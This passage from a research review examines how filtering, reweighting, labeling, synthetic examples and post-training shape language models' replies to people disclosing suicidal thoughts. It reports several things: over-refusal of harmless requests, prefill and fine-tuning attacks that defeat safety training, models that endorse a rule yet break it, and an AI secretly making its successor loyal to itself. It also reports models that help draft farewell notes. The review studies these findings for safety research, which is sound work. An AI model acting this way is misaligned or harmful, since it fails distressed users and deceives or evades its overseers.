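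Filtering has had no such success with toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference depends on what the model has to learn. Specialist knowledge is precise and comes from few documents, so removing them keeps the model from learning it. A model doesn't need precise knowledge to be insulting or to go along with a harmful request, and it can pick up those tendencies almost anywhere.

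If they are right, filtering could keep many instructions for self-harm out of a model, but it would be less effective against encouragement. The sympathy and good wishes on "pro-choice" forums also appear in ordinary messages, and they are dangerous because of the disclosure they answer.

Even knowledge is difficult to remove if a model can infer it from harmless text. *Beyond Safe Data* showed this in an artificial world of compounds and their effects. The researchers kept text saying what harm a compound causes, since a patient might need to know, but removed text that started from the harm and named a compound that would produce it. The model, which had only 135 million parameters, could often reverse the permitted statements. When attackers supplied the first words of its reply, it gave a harmful answer 30.6% of the time, and harmless fine-tuning raised the attack success rate to 43.2%.

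Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. Developers who filter self-harm instructions face a similar choice, because the facts in safety warnings protect most readers but could endanger a few.

### When harmful text made a model easier to correct

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether a model is easier to correct if its training data contains more of what it should avoid. They pretrained versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus posts from an anonymous message board known for offensive content. They increased the share of these posts across versions in steps of 5%, up to 25% of the data. Each version was trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens.

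The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table compares models trained with none of the offensive posts and with 10%, using prompts that include hostile statements about minority groups. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

| Correction | No offensive posts | 10% offensive posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
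| Training on example conversations | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Training on preferences between replies | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Before correction, the model that had seen offensive posts was more toxic than the one that had not. After every kind of correction it was less toxic, although training on example conversations made very little difference. Steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes, worked best when about 10% of the training text was offensive. With larger shares, the steered models became more toxic again. Strong steering also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and this effect was greater for the model that had seen the offensive posts.

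Li and colleagues explain the result by how models represent concepts. They treat each concept i as a direction vᵢ, of length 1, in the model's internal activity, and measure how much it overlaps with its nearest neighbor:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j.

If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, some of the concepts must overlap. In a very small artificial model, a rare concept overlapped less with others as more examples of it were added. Less overlap should make it easier to suppress toxicity without suppressing something useful.

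The same might be true of crisis talk. A model trained on few examples of people warmly accepting a suicide plan might not represent that acceptance separately from ordinary warmth. Training it to avoid such acceptance could then weaken its ordinary warmth too, leaving the model safe but cold. Nobody has tested this, however, and the experiment used very different data. Its offensive posts were mostly hostile rather than kind, and 10% is far more than the roughly 1% of web pages that promote self-harm and related behavior.

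*Safety Pretraining* found something similar for harmful requests. The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models, gave them safety training, and then fine-tuned them on math problems, which tends to weaken safety training. Attacks then succeeded 38.8% of the time against the model trained on web text not filtered for safety, and 43.8% of the time against the model trained only on text that scored 0. Adding rewritten and synthetic safety text cut the rate to 20.0%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) suggests that adding examples may not require matching filters.

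But this filter was extremely strict, and it removed casual mentions of stressful topics along with encouragement of self-harm. The comparison didn't include a model trained on data with only the text that scored 4 or 5 removed. Filtering only that text would be a more useful test for crisis talk, because it would come closer to removing pro-self-harm threads while keeping peer support.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, offers limited support for the same conclusion. The team trained four models of the same size. Three received rewritten safety text and example refusals, starting at the beginning of pretraining, 20% of the way through or 60% of the way through. The fourth saw only safe text throughout, and with ordinary text generation it was the least safe of the four base models. Because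 the other three all received extra safety text, the experiment doesn't show that a model trained on unfiltered text would also have been safer than the fourth.

### Why filtering medicine gave a different result

Rathi and Radford's experiment is the main reason to doubt that filtering generally makes models harder to correct. They removed medical text, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

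They then trained chat versions of the largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on data with medical tokens replaced refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. Filtering out whole documents worked badly, because the resulting model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions.

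Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model had an easy task because it only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Toxicity is different, since toxic remarks consist largely of words that also appear in harmless text. The same is true of encouragement of suicide, so their success with medicine probably wouldn't carry over to it. Rathi and Radford, however, expect filtering to work for less clearly defined traits as well.

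Their explanation also suggests that removing distressed people's language from pretraining could be dangerous. A disclosure would then look unfamiliar to the model, and refusal training might very easily teach the model to refuse it. Refusing unfamiliar questions was the goal in the medical experiment, but refusing someone who has just revealed suicidal thoughts would be the failure that Goel and colleagues warn about.

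Filtering could also make a model worse at judging risk. The filtered models could still recognize that a passage was medical, but they were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. By analogy, a model trained without crisis talk might notice that someone is distressed but struggle to tell a passing wish to be dead from a suicide plan.

Loss masking might avoid some of these problems. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) proposes a similar method, in which a model reads risky text and learns from the safe tokens around it without learning to produce the risky ones. Rathi and Radford point out that a model still reads masked text, so it may learn something from it. That is a weakness when the text contains dangerous instructions, but it could be an advantage with disclosures, since a model has to understand a distressed message to answer it but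 never needs to write one.

Before using this method on crisis threads, developers would need a classifier that could recognize when a kind reply accepts someone's plan to harm themselves. They would also need to test the method at full scale, because *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* leaves its use throughout pretraining to future work.

### Whose words the filters discard

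Filters can remove text by or about some groups more than others. Arnett and colleagues cite research showing that filters meant to block pornography also remove text by or about LGBT people, and text in African American English. If the lost pages include accounts of distress, models will have fewer examples of how people in these groups describe it and how others support them.

Classifiers also react to words that people in distress are likely to use. Arnett and colleagues tested one that seemed oversensitive to words such as "fear" and tended to give higher toxicity scores to texts with many capital letters. Their texts were historical documents, on which classifiers built for web pages do poorly, but a frightened person's post can also contain such words and many capital letters.

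In *Safety Pretraining*, Llama 3.1-8B mistakenly scored an article about a student's robotic sunglasses 4 out of 5 for a "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". The article had opened with a joke about the sun. The researchers chose other models for the final filter, partly because the Llama models often overestimated risk. They still used the higher of two classifiers' scores, deliberately accepting more false alarms so that the filter would miss less of the harmful text.

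Nobody appears to have measured how often such filters discard supportive replies to suicidal people. The audit of web corpora described earlier gives some reason to expect a high rate, because its classifier raised many false alarms about self-harm in testing.

Losing this text could make models worse at recognizing distress. In Li and colleagues' experiment, models became steadily better at detecting toxic text as the share of offensive posts in their training data rose. People who are suicidal often write indirectly, and GPT-4o-mini misinterpreted one person's mention of a farewell letter. A model could learn to recognize such hints from posts by people who use them. It would have fewer chances to learn this from prevention pages, which tend to describe warning signs plainly.

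Filtering could also change the model's default response. In the worked example, a filter that removed both kinds of forum would leave only professional pages. The chance of encouraging harm would fall to zero, and the chance of naming a helpline would rise from 36% to 90%. By those two measures, this would be the safest model in the example. But everything it learned about answering a disclosure would come from pages that address readers in general. Strict filtering might therefore strengthen current models' tendency to answer a disclosure with an advice page.

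### What developers report doing in 2026

Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading AI companies use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one of the most recent public accounts, describes an open model pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company removed duplicates, sexual material and personal data, and left filters for individual harms to future work. It therefore probably didn't filter Beam's pretraining data specifically for self-harm.

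Reflection relied on later training for much of Beam's safety. In its tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures don't show how Beam would respond to a user who disclosed distress.

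## What does reweighting or adding better examples achieve?

Developers can also leave harmful text in the corpus and change what a model learns from it by showing the model some text more often, labeling good and bad passages, or adding examples of the behavior they want. In one experiment on AI behavior, adding examples cut a model's bad choices from 45% to 9%, while filtering cut them only to 31%. As with filtering, applying these results to crisis conversations is an inference.

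### Showing some text more often

Reweighting gives each document d a weight w_d in the training objective:

L(θ) = −Σ_d w_d log p_θ(d).

Filtering sets a document's weight to 0, ordinary training sets it to 1, and showing the model the document three times raises it to about 3. According to Sam and colleagues, developers usually adjust the shares of whole data sources, largely because finer adjustments take too much computation. But support forums are rarely a separate source, so to show a model more peer support, developers would first need a classifier to find it among billions of web pages.

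In the worked example with invented numbers, peer-support forums had a weight of 0.6, professional pages 0.3 and a pro-self-harm community 0.1. If the developers quadruple the peer-support text, the chance of a reply that encourages harm falls from 6.6% to 3.0%, and the chance of one naming a helpline falls from 36% to 23%. If they quadruple the professional pages, the chance of encouraging harm falls to 3.5%, but the chance of naming a helpline rises to 62%. Both changes reduce harmful replies about equally, so the choice between them mostly affects what kind of help the model offers.

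Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested a finer version that weights each sentence by

w = exp(R / β),

where R is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic, and β controls how much toxicity matters. If β is 0.5, a sentence that is 90% likely to be toxic counts about a sixth as much as a harmless one. This reduced toxic output, but labeling the sentences worked better.

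### Labeling good and bad text

In the labeled version, a tag before each sentence marked it as good or bad. The model learned from all the text, and the researchers then prompted it with the "good" tag to generate text. The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with labels. Adding labels only in later fine-tuning helped much less.

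Korbak and colleagues also found that labeling each sentence worked substantially better than labeling whole documents. Sentence labels could be useful for crisis threads because they could separate harmful replies from helpful ones in the same thread, which a document filter can't do.

However, their classifier scored each sentence separately, so it would probably give a good label to a kindly worded reply that accepts someone's plan to die. A classifier for crisis threads would have to read the disclosure along with the reply. Models trained on labeled data also still learn the bad way of replying, although they resisted prompts designed to provoke toxic output better than ordinary models did.

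*Beyond Safe Data* proposes Safety Reflection Pretraining, which uses labels to train a model to monitor its own writing. The researchers divided each document into segments of up to about 100 words, used a small classifier to label each segment either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category of harm, and inserted the labels into the text. After an unsafe label, they added a marker that ends the text, so that a model would learn to stop when it labeled its own writing unsafe. The post-training examples contained labels in the same format.

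The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and attacked them by supplying the first 20 characters of a harmful answer. The table shows how often the models complied.

| Where the model saw verdicts | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% |
| Both | 7.5% |

Verdicts in pretraining gave no protection against this attack unless post-training continued the habit. When it did, the attack succeeded less than half as often as it did with post-training alone. The verdicts also helped the model recognize more unsafe responses, raising the share from 80% to 91%. The protection was fragile when users could fine-tune the model freely, with harmful compliance rising to 20.8% after fine-tuning on math problems and 79.5% on harmful examples.

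This design could cause harm in crisis conversations. If the classifier judged a suicidal post unsafe, the end marker would fall between the post and its replies. The model could then learn that text stops after someone discloses suicidal feelings, when a distressed person needs a reply. Developers could avoid this by judging only the replies and noting, for example, when one accepts a plan to die.

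### Adding examples of good conduct

The best evidence on added examples comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, which tested whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much text about AI systems behaving badly. The researchers pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied the text about AI. They filtered most of it out for one model. For others, they kept it and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems acting well or badly in high-stakes situations. These included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots.

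Each test question offered an AI two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor could follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to itself. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action on the 2,671 questions whose situations the synthetic documents covered. All the models went through the same post-training, and the last column gives results when they were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

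| Text about AI | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 34% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 28% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good examples added only in midtraining | 6% | 14% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad examples added only in midtraining | 67% | 42% |

Adding good examples reduced bad choices much more than filtering did, and most of the effect remained after post-training. The examples also helped on 1,503 questions for which the team had written no documents, cutting the base model's bad choices from 40% to 6%. The researchers point out that their good examples often show an AI considering the bad action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model's training data rarely showed an AI facing such a choice. The added text lowered average scores on general benchmarks by two to four percentage points.

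When the team added bad examples throughout training, the finished model behaved better than the one trained only on the ordinary text, possibly because post-training corrected it more easily, as in Li and colleagues' experiment with offensive posts. But adding bad examples only in midtraining made the finished model worse. The model trained on them throughout also began to improve early in midtraining, while it was still training on them, and the team couldn't explain why. These results don't justify adding pro-self-harm threads to a corpus.

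The test has several limits. Guessing would produce bad choices 50% of the time, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect confusion as much as a bad tendency. The models only had to choose a letter, and a model that can pick the better of two replies to a disclosure might still write a poor one. The team also trained each version only once. The effect seems narrow too, since the good examples barely changed the models' scores for broad traits such as agreeableness, so documents about AI systems accepting shutdown probably wouldn't make a model kinder to someone in distress.

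Stories with well-behaved AI characters were much less effective than documents about specific dilemmas. Much of the text in the stories was plot and scenery, and they rarely covered the situations in the test.

The team estimates that each model cost about $35,000 to train. The missing experiment on crisis conversations would train one model on each of three versions of a corpus, so at this scale it might cost a little over $100,000, plus the clinicians' time.

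### Rewriting harmful pages

*Safety Pretraining* added examples made from harmful web pages, which produced the drop in successful attacks from 43.8% to 20.0% mentioned earlier. Adding rewritten versions of moderately harmful pages lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding conversations made from the worst pages, in which an assistant refuses a request, lowered it to 25.1%, and adding lessons explaining why the requests were wrong lowered it to 20.0%. The rate fell further, to 8.4%, when warning markers were put in harmful text and the model generated text in a way that avoids continuations likely to lead to a marker.

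The same methods could work poorly for crisis conversations. The rewriting instructions specified formats such as a podcast for middle school students, a textbook chapter or a parent's talk with a child. A thread in which people answer a suicidal stranger would become an explanation of why suicide is a sensitive subject. The model would still learn the information but, as with strict filtering, would lose the examples of how to reply to someone in crisis.

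Adding refusals to pretraining data carries a different risk, that the model will refuse harmless requests. *Safety Pretraining* found no increase in such refusals, but later tests of its finished model, SafeLM, did. In one test, SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless requests, including one for help with a diaper advertisement. That was about twice the rate of the models it was compared with. Different post-training lowered the rate to 17.3%, so the refusals added to pretraining can't be the only cause. Even so, developers who add refusals of self-harm requests should probably also add replies to disclosures, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse the whole subject.

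### When later training overrides the examples

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a few later examples can undo the effect of a lot of added text. They gave models documents about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of rules even when it costs them money. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter also maximized profit. In later decisions where the two conflicted, the largest model, which had read 190 million tokens of these documents, followed the charter 90% of the time.

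The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 decisions, or 2%, with ones that favored profit. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change, although it still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. By analogy, a model might explain good crisis practice well and still not follow it. A small number of post-training examples that answer every mention of suicide with a phone number could be enough to cause this.

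Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning. The documents raised the largest model's compliance with these rules from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described the rules without showing anyone following them. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of teaching values through documents, but it lacks a clean comparison with example conversations. For crisis conversations, it is safer to assume that a model needs examples of people asking about suicide, not just a guideline that recommends asking.

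### Whether to start early

The evidence is mixed on when to add the examples. In *Alignment Pretraining*, midtraining alone produced most of the benefit. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found a large advantage in starting earlier in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They added short first-person reflections to about 10% of their training documents. In each reflection, an assistant comments on what it has just read, guided by a written set of values. Their largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens.

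The model that saw reflections throughout pretraining did 19 percentage points better than one that saw them only at the end on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections. In smaller models the gap was about four points. Against attempts to trick the model into answering harmful requests, adding reflections only at the end worked at least as well as including them throughout. Sam and colleagues found that the best time to start also depends on how the finished model generates text.

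Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* closely resembled its test questions, while the dilemmas used by Minder and colleagues did not resemble their reflections. People disclose distress in ways that no set of examples can fully anticipate, which is a reason to start early. But starting early improved results on the dilemmas only when post-training used examples in the same style as the reflections.

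Adding reflections could also be an alternative to deleting recovery posts. The researchers kept the pages that the strict classifier from *Safety Pretraining* marked as harmful and added a reflection to each. In a crisis thread, the reflection could be a caring first-person response to the person who posted. The first person seems to matter, because third-person reflections did little to teach the values in smaller tests.

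### How much crisis text there is

If developers followed *Alignment Pretraining* and devoted 1% of 500 billion tokens to crisis conversations, they would need 5 billion tokens. *MentalBERT* gives an idea of how much real text is available. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used 13,671,785 sentences from seven Reddit communities, including r/SuicideWatch and r/depression, to train models that detect mental disorders. At 15 to 20 tokens per sentence, that is 0.2 to 0.3 billion tokens, so developers would have to repeat the whole corpus about 20 times.

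Good replies are even scarcer. The r/SuicideWatch study described earlier collected 149,144 comments over ten months. A sample of them averaged 55 words. If the rest did too, the full set would contain roughly 10 million tokens, or 0.2% of what the developers need, and many of those comments wouldn't be good examples.

Most of the added text would therefore have to be synthetic or repeated. Adding it only in midtraining would reduce the amount to about 500 million tokens, still 50 times as much as those ten months of replies.

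### What the examples would have to contain

Examples based on safe-messaging guidelines and crisis practice would need to show whole conversations, because a single reply can't show someone waiting for an answer. Each disclosure would need to stay with its replies, which Dolma did not ensure. Some disclosures should be plain statements, and others should be vague or indirect, such as a mention of a farewell letter. The replies should respond to what the person said, ask directly about suicide, accept the person's feelings without accepting a plan, and help them reach someone who can stay with them. The replies should never give details of a method, even when asking whether the person has one in mind.

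The examples should also cover conversations that go badly. Someone might refuse to call a helpline because they fear a police visit, or get angry at being asked. The longer a conversation went on, the less often OLMo-2-32b invited the person to say more, so the examples need to show a helper who is still asking questions at the seventh turn.

*Alignment Pretraining* suggests that examples also show the worse option. A document might describe a volunteer who reads "I don't really want to be here anymore", thinks about pasting in a phone number, and realizes that the person might take it as the end of the conversation. She asks whether the person is thinking about suicide, and gives them the number after the two of them have talked about who could be with the person that night.

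How the documents portray distressed people could also matter. *Social Priors* (2026) studies how descriptions of AI users affect a model's trust and cooperation, and some of its training documents portray users as mostly trying to manipulate the system. Crisis examples implying that people exaggerate their pain for attention might make a model suspicious of distressed users.

### Who would check them

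Experts couldn't read 5 billion tokens. At an average of 500 tokens per example, there would be 10 million examples, and checking each for five minutes would take more than 400 years of full-time work. Clinicians, crisis counselors and people who have been suicidal could instead write the standard, review a random sample and correct the instructions given to the model that writes the text.

Checking a random sample can also miss many bad examples. If reviewers found nothing wrong in 3,000 randomly chosen examples, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% were bad, but a dataset of 10 million could still contain nearly 10,000 bad ones. Models could screen the examples that people don't review. *Social Priors* used models to check its documents' type, tone and factual consistency, but cautions that such checks can miss problems in how an assistant behaves.

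The reviewers would first have to agree on what a good reply is, and the groups of clinicians behind current tests do not agree. Requiring consensus can also remove important guidance, as it did with #chatsafe's advice to ask about suicide. A model trained only on replies that every reviewer approved might never learn to ask users about suicide.

### The risk of uniform replies

Synthetic examples tend to repeat the habits of the model that writes them. If one of today's models wrote 10 million crisis conversations, it could pass on the stock phrases that developers hoped to replace.

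*Alignment Pretraining* used six models to write its documents, and *Safety Pretraining* used 12 different rewriting instructions. Both approaches should add variety, but conversations that open differently can still be alike, so developers would also need to vary who is in distress, how they describe it, how long the replies are and what happens in the end. Repeating real conversations avoids the synthetic style, but the model then sees the same few people over and over.

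### Using people's posts without asking

To protect privacy, Ji and colleagues used only public, anonymous posts, didn't collect user profiles, and didn't try to identify or contact anyone. But they don't describe asking the posters for permission. Somebody who posts on r/SuicideWatch is writing to whoever might answer, and probably isn't thinking about language models. Many people in the British forum survey felt safe to speak because they were anonymous.

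A license from Reddit gives a company the platform's permission, which isn't the same as asking the person who posted. Even with usernames removed, a relative or an employer may recognize the story. Models sometimes reproduce parts of their training text word for word, and repeating a post 20 times in the training data makes this more likely. A user who regrets a post can delete it from the forum, but that doesn't remove it from a model already trained on it.

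Rewriting posts with another model hides the original wording but still uses the person's story without their agreement. Developers could instead pay peer supporters and people who have recovered to write training conversations with invented details. That would produce far fewer examples, perhaps too few for pretraining, but every writer would know how their words would be used.

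## What does correction after pretraining fix, and what does it leave?

Developers can also correct a model after pretraining instead of changing the pretraining data, and this is mostly what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe doing for distressed users. Recent models are much less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide outright, and a page of good instructions can remove most of the faults that testers find in a single reply. Models still do worse when hints of distress are subtle or conversations run long. Nobody appears to have tested whether ways of replying learned from forums persist after this correction.

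### Tools that change the model

The simplest method is to have writers answer sample disclosures and train the model on their replies. The model still learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but the loss is usually computed only on the reply. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI consulted more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, some of whom wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts.

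Preference training uses comparisons instead. Raters choose between two replies, and developers fit a score R so that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

They then train the model to write replies that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. The ideal result of this training is

p_new(reply) ∝ p_old(reply) × exp(R(reply) / β),

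where β is the strength of the penalty. In the worked example with invented numbers, the base model encouraged harm in 6.6% of its replies. If those replies scored 5β lower than the others, the rate would fall to about 0.05%. It would never reach zero, because the formula makes a reply rarer without deleting it. The formula also says little about messages unlike those used in training.

Anthropic trains Claude with rewards based partly on people's feedback and partly on data generated from the company's own idea of Claude's character.

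A written policy changes a model's behavior only when developers use it to guide writers, raters or automated graders. OpenAI's policies include detailed guides, called taxonomies, that describe good and bad replies in sensitive conversations. In 2025 the company also revised its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, adding that they should pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. A model can still learn to recite a policy without following it, as the experiment with the trading charter showed.

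### Tools that surround the model

Other tools don't change the model itself. A system prompt gives the model instructions before the user's first message, and the one on Claude.ai includes guidance on sensitive conversations. A detector is separate software that scans a conversation for signs of risk and triggers an action if it finds them.

Companies respond to signs of distress in different ways. On Claude.ai, a banner offers helplines suited to the user's country. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to its slower reasoning models because they apply safety guidelines more consistently. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes Google's addition of a one-touch way to chat with, call or text a crisis line from Gemini. Once this option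 appears, it stays visible for the rest of the conversation.

Companies can also use a detector to alert someone the user knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative. If software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message that includes none of the chat. Parents of teenagers with linked accounts already receive similar alerts. *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that Google appears to be building some for Gemini too.

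| Tool | Changes the model? | Effect on a disclosure | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example replies | Yes | The model imitates the writers' answers | Disclosures unlike the examples |
| Preference training | Yes | The model favors replies that score well | Raters may prefer polish to listening |
| Written policy | Only through other tools | Sets the standard for examples and scores | The model may endorse it without following it |
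| System prompt | No | The model reads guidance first | Its influence may fade, and other apps may lack it |
| Detector | No | Software shows resources, switches models or alerts someone | Indirect or unusual signs of distress |

The distinction matters to anyone who uses a chatbot that another company built on the developer's model, because they get the trained model but not necessarily the developer's system prompt, banner or detector.

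The most detailed evidence on detectors concerns Ash, a chatbot made for mental health support. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its two-step system. A fast classifier flags any message that might suggest suicide or self-injury, and a slower language model checks the flags. If the language model confirms the risk, the app shows a crisis banner and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

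The researchers sampled 20,000 real conversations and had an automated judge flag signs of risk. Clinicians then read the flagged conversations that the detector had missed. They found three mentions of self-injury that had received no crisis resources, but no such cases of suicide risk. Those three were 0.38% of the flagged sessions, which implies about 790 flagged sessions. The true number of misses could be higher, because clinicians never saw cases that both the judge and the detector overlooked. Four of the six researchers work for Ash's maker. The researchers also counted a conversation as a success if crisis resources appeared, regardless of the quality of the rest of the reply.

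### What the companies measured

The companies report large improvements, nearly all on their own tests. The table gives the results for suicide and self-harm. The Anthropic rows compare Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5. All three companies have since released newer models.

| Test | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's real conversations, 2025 | OpenAI's estimate | 65% fewer replies that fell short of policy |
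| 630 replies in difficult conversations, 2025 | Clinicians working with OpenAI | 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o |
| Over 1,000 difficult conversations, 2025 | OpenAI's automated graders | Compliance rose from 77% to 91% |
| Long conversations with gradually emerging risk, 2026 | OpenAI | Safe responses improved by 50% |
| Single messages with clear risk, 2025 | Anthropic | Appropriate replies rose from 97.2% to 98.6% |
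| Conversations of several turns, 2025 | Anthropic | Appropriate replies rose from 56% to 86% |
| Continuing real conversations that had gone wrong, 2025 | Anthropic | Appropriate replies rose from 36% to 91% |

The 77% and 91% figures are the best evidence that later training helped, because they compare two versions of GPT-5. The earlier version dates from August 2025, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to October 3. The estimate for real conversations also reflects product changes made around the same time. The clinicians compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an older model that probably differed in its pretraining as well. Anthropic's comparisons have the same problem, but the company ran its tests without the system prompt, so the prompt can't explain the gains.

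OpenAI doesn't say how often ChatGPT's real replies fell short before the 65% reduction, which could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings, so part of the measured improvement depends on whose standard of a good reply the company adopted.

Google has published no comparable figures. Jones Bell and Richardson write that the company trains Gemini to encourage people to seek help and to avoid validating urges to self-harm, but they give no measurements of this training's effect.

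### What outside testers found

Independent evidence supports the claim that models have improved. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with dozens of models, playing users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymized patterns from real chats to make its simulated users more realistic, but they didn't do the scoring.

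The same test found that models increasingly mix help and harm in one reply. For example, a model may urge someone to seek support and also help with a farewell note. Most of the models helped too readily with such tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. Older systems were more likely to produce the harmful material without expressing concern, so the newer replies are an improvement, but the material in them is still harmful.

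Models also handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases in tests by the company Mpathic, reported in Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Fifty licensed clinicians designed the 300 role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long. Models did worse in a separate test on eating disorders, where users presented their symptoms as dieting, discipline or fitness. Pro-eating-disorder communities use much the same framing, so a model would have to recognize it to avoid going along with it.

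### Telling a model how to reply

*Risk and Refusal*, published in October 2026, is the most careful test of what instructions can correct. Goel and colleagues gave eight models posts from three collections: 1,504 from r/SuicideWatch, 1,500 from a collection of social media posts labeled for self-harm, and 243 from X that annotators had labeled as self-harm. Each model answered every post under four conditions:

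1. **Baseline:** a brief instruction to be kind, clear and helpful.
2. **Labels:** information about the distress detected in the post, such as loneliness, feeling like a burden, or self-harm.
3. **Protocol:** instructions developed with clinicians for replying at three levels of concern, with the model choosing the level.
4. **Both:** the protocol, with the level chosen from the labels.

GPT-5-nano then graded each reply without information about which model or condition produced it. It labeled refusals, including bare referrals and generic sympathy, and checked for 29 possible faults of five kinds: inattention to danger or distress, stigma, inaccurate information, uncritical agreement and overconfidence. The table shows what percentage of replies to r/SuicideWatch posts had at least one fault.

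| Model | Baseline | Labels | Protocol | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 63.9 | 62.6 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5 | 71.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.7 | 64.4 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3 | 59.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.8 | 49.9 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4 | 56.7 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5 | 26.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17.8 | 18.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

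Labels made models more willing to engage but no safer. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but its replies contained faults significantly more often, as did those of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-3-27B). On the X posts, labels raised Gemma-3-27B's rate of inaccurate information, including poor choices of support services, from 13.6% to 63.2%.

Part of the increase may come from the prompt, which instructed models not to mention the labels explicitly. Some may have avoided mentioning suicide as a result. That would fit the results for GPT-4o-mini, whose inattention rate rose from 37.7% to 55.1% while its other rates barely changed. This is an inference, but it suggests that information about risk does little to help a model that can't respond to it appropriately.

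The protocol did much better, significantly reducing faults in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and collection by itself and in all 24 with the labels. One exception was Gemini 3.8 Flash on the X posts, where the fault rate stayed at about 17% with the protocol alone but fell to 2.1% when the researchers supplied the level of concern. The model may have assigned many of those posts to the protocol's lowest level, which tells it not to raise suicide unless the post calls for it. If so, it could reply properly when given the right level of concern but failed to identify that level itself.

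These results concern instructions, which didn't change the models. The models could already write a safer reply but didn't by default, as the DistressBench results also suggested.

The size of the improvement is less certain. The protocol instructs models to name the danger and refer the person to help, and several of the 29 items check for both. Its crisis level also calls for a short reply without general advice, which leaves fewer chances for mistakes. Each test consisted of one post and one reply, and clinicians didn't score the full set. A low fault rate doesn't show that a suicidal reader would find the reply helpful.

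### Turning away people who only disclose

Most of these models now rarely refuse. At baseline, six of the eight refused no more than 3.3% of r/SuicideWatch posts, even when bare referrals and generic sympathy were counted as refusals. Phi-4-mini refused 21.5%. The protocol alone lowered its rate only to 10.7%, while the protocol and labels together lowered it to 0.7%.

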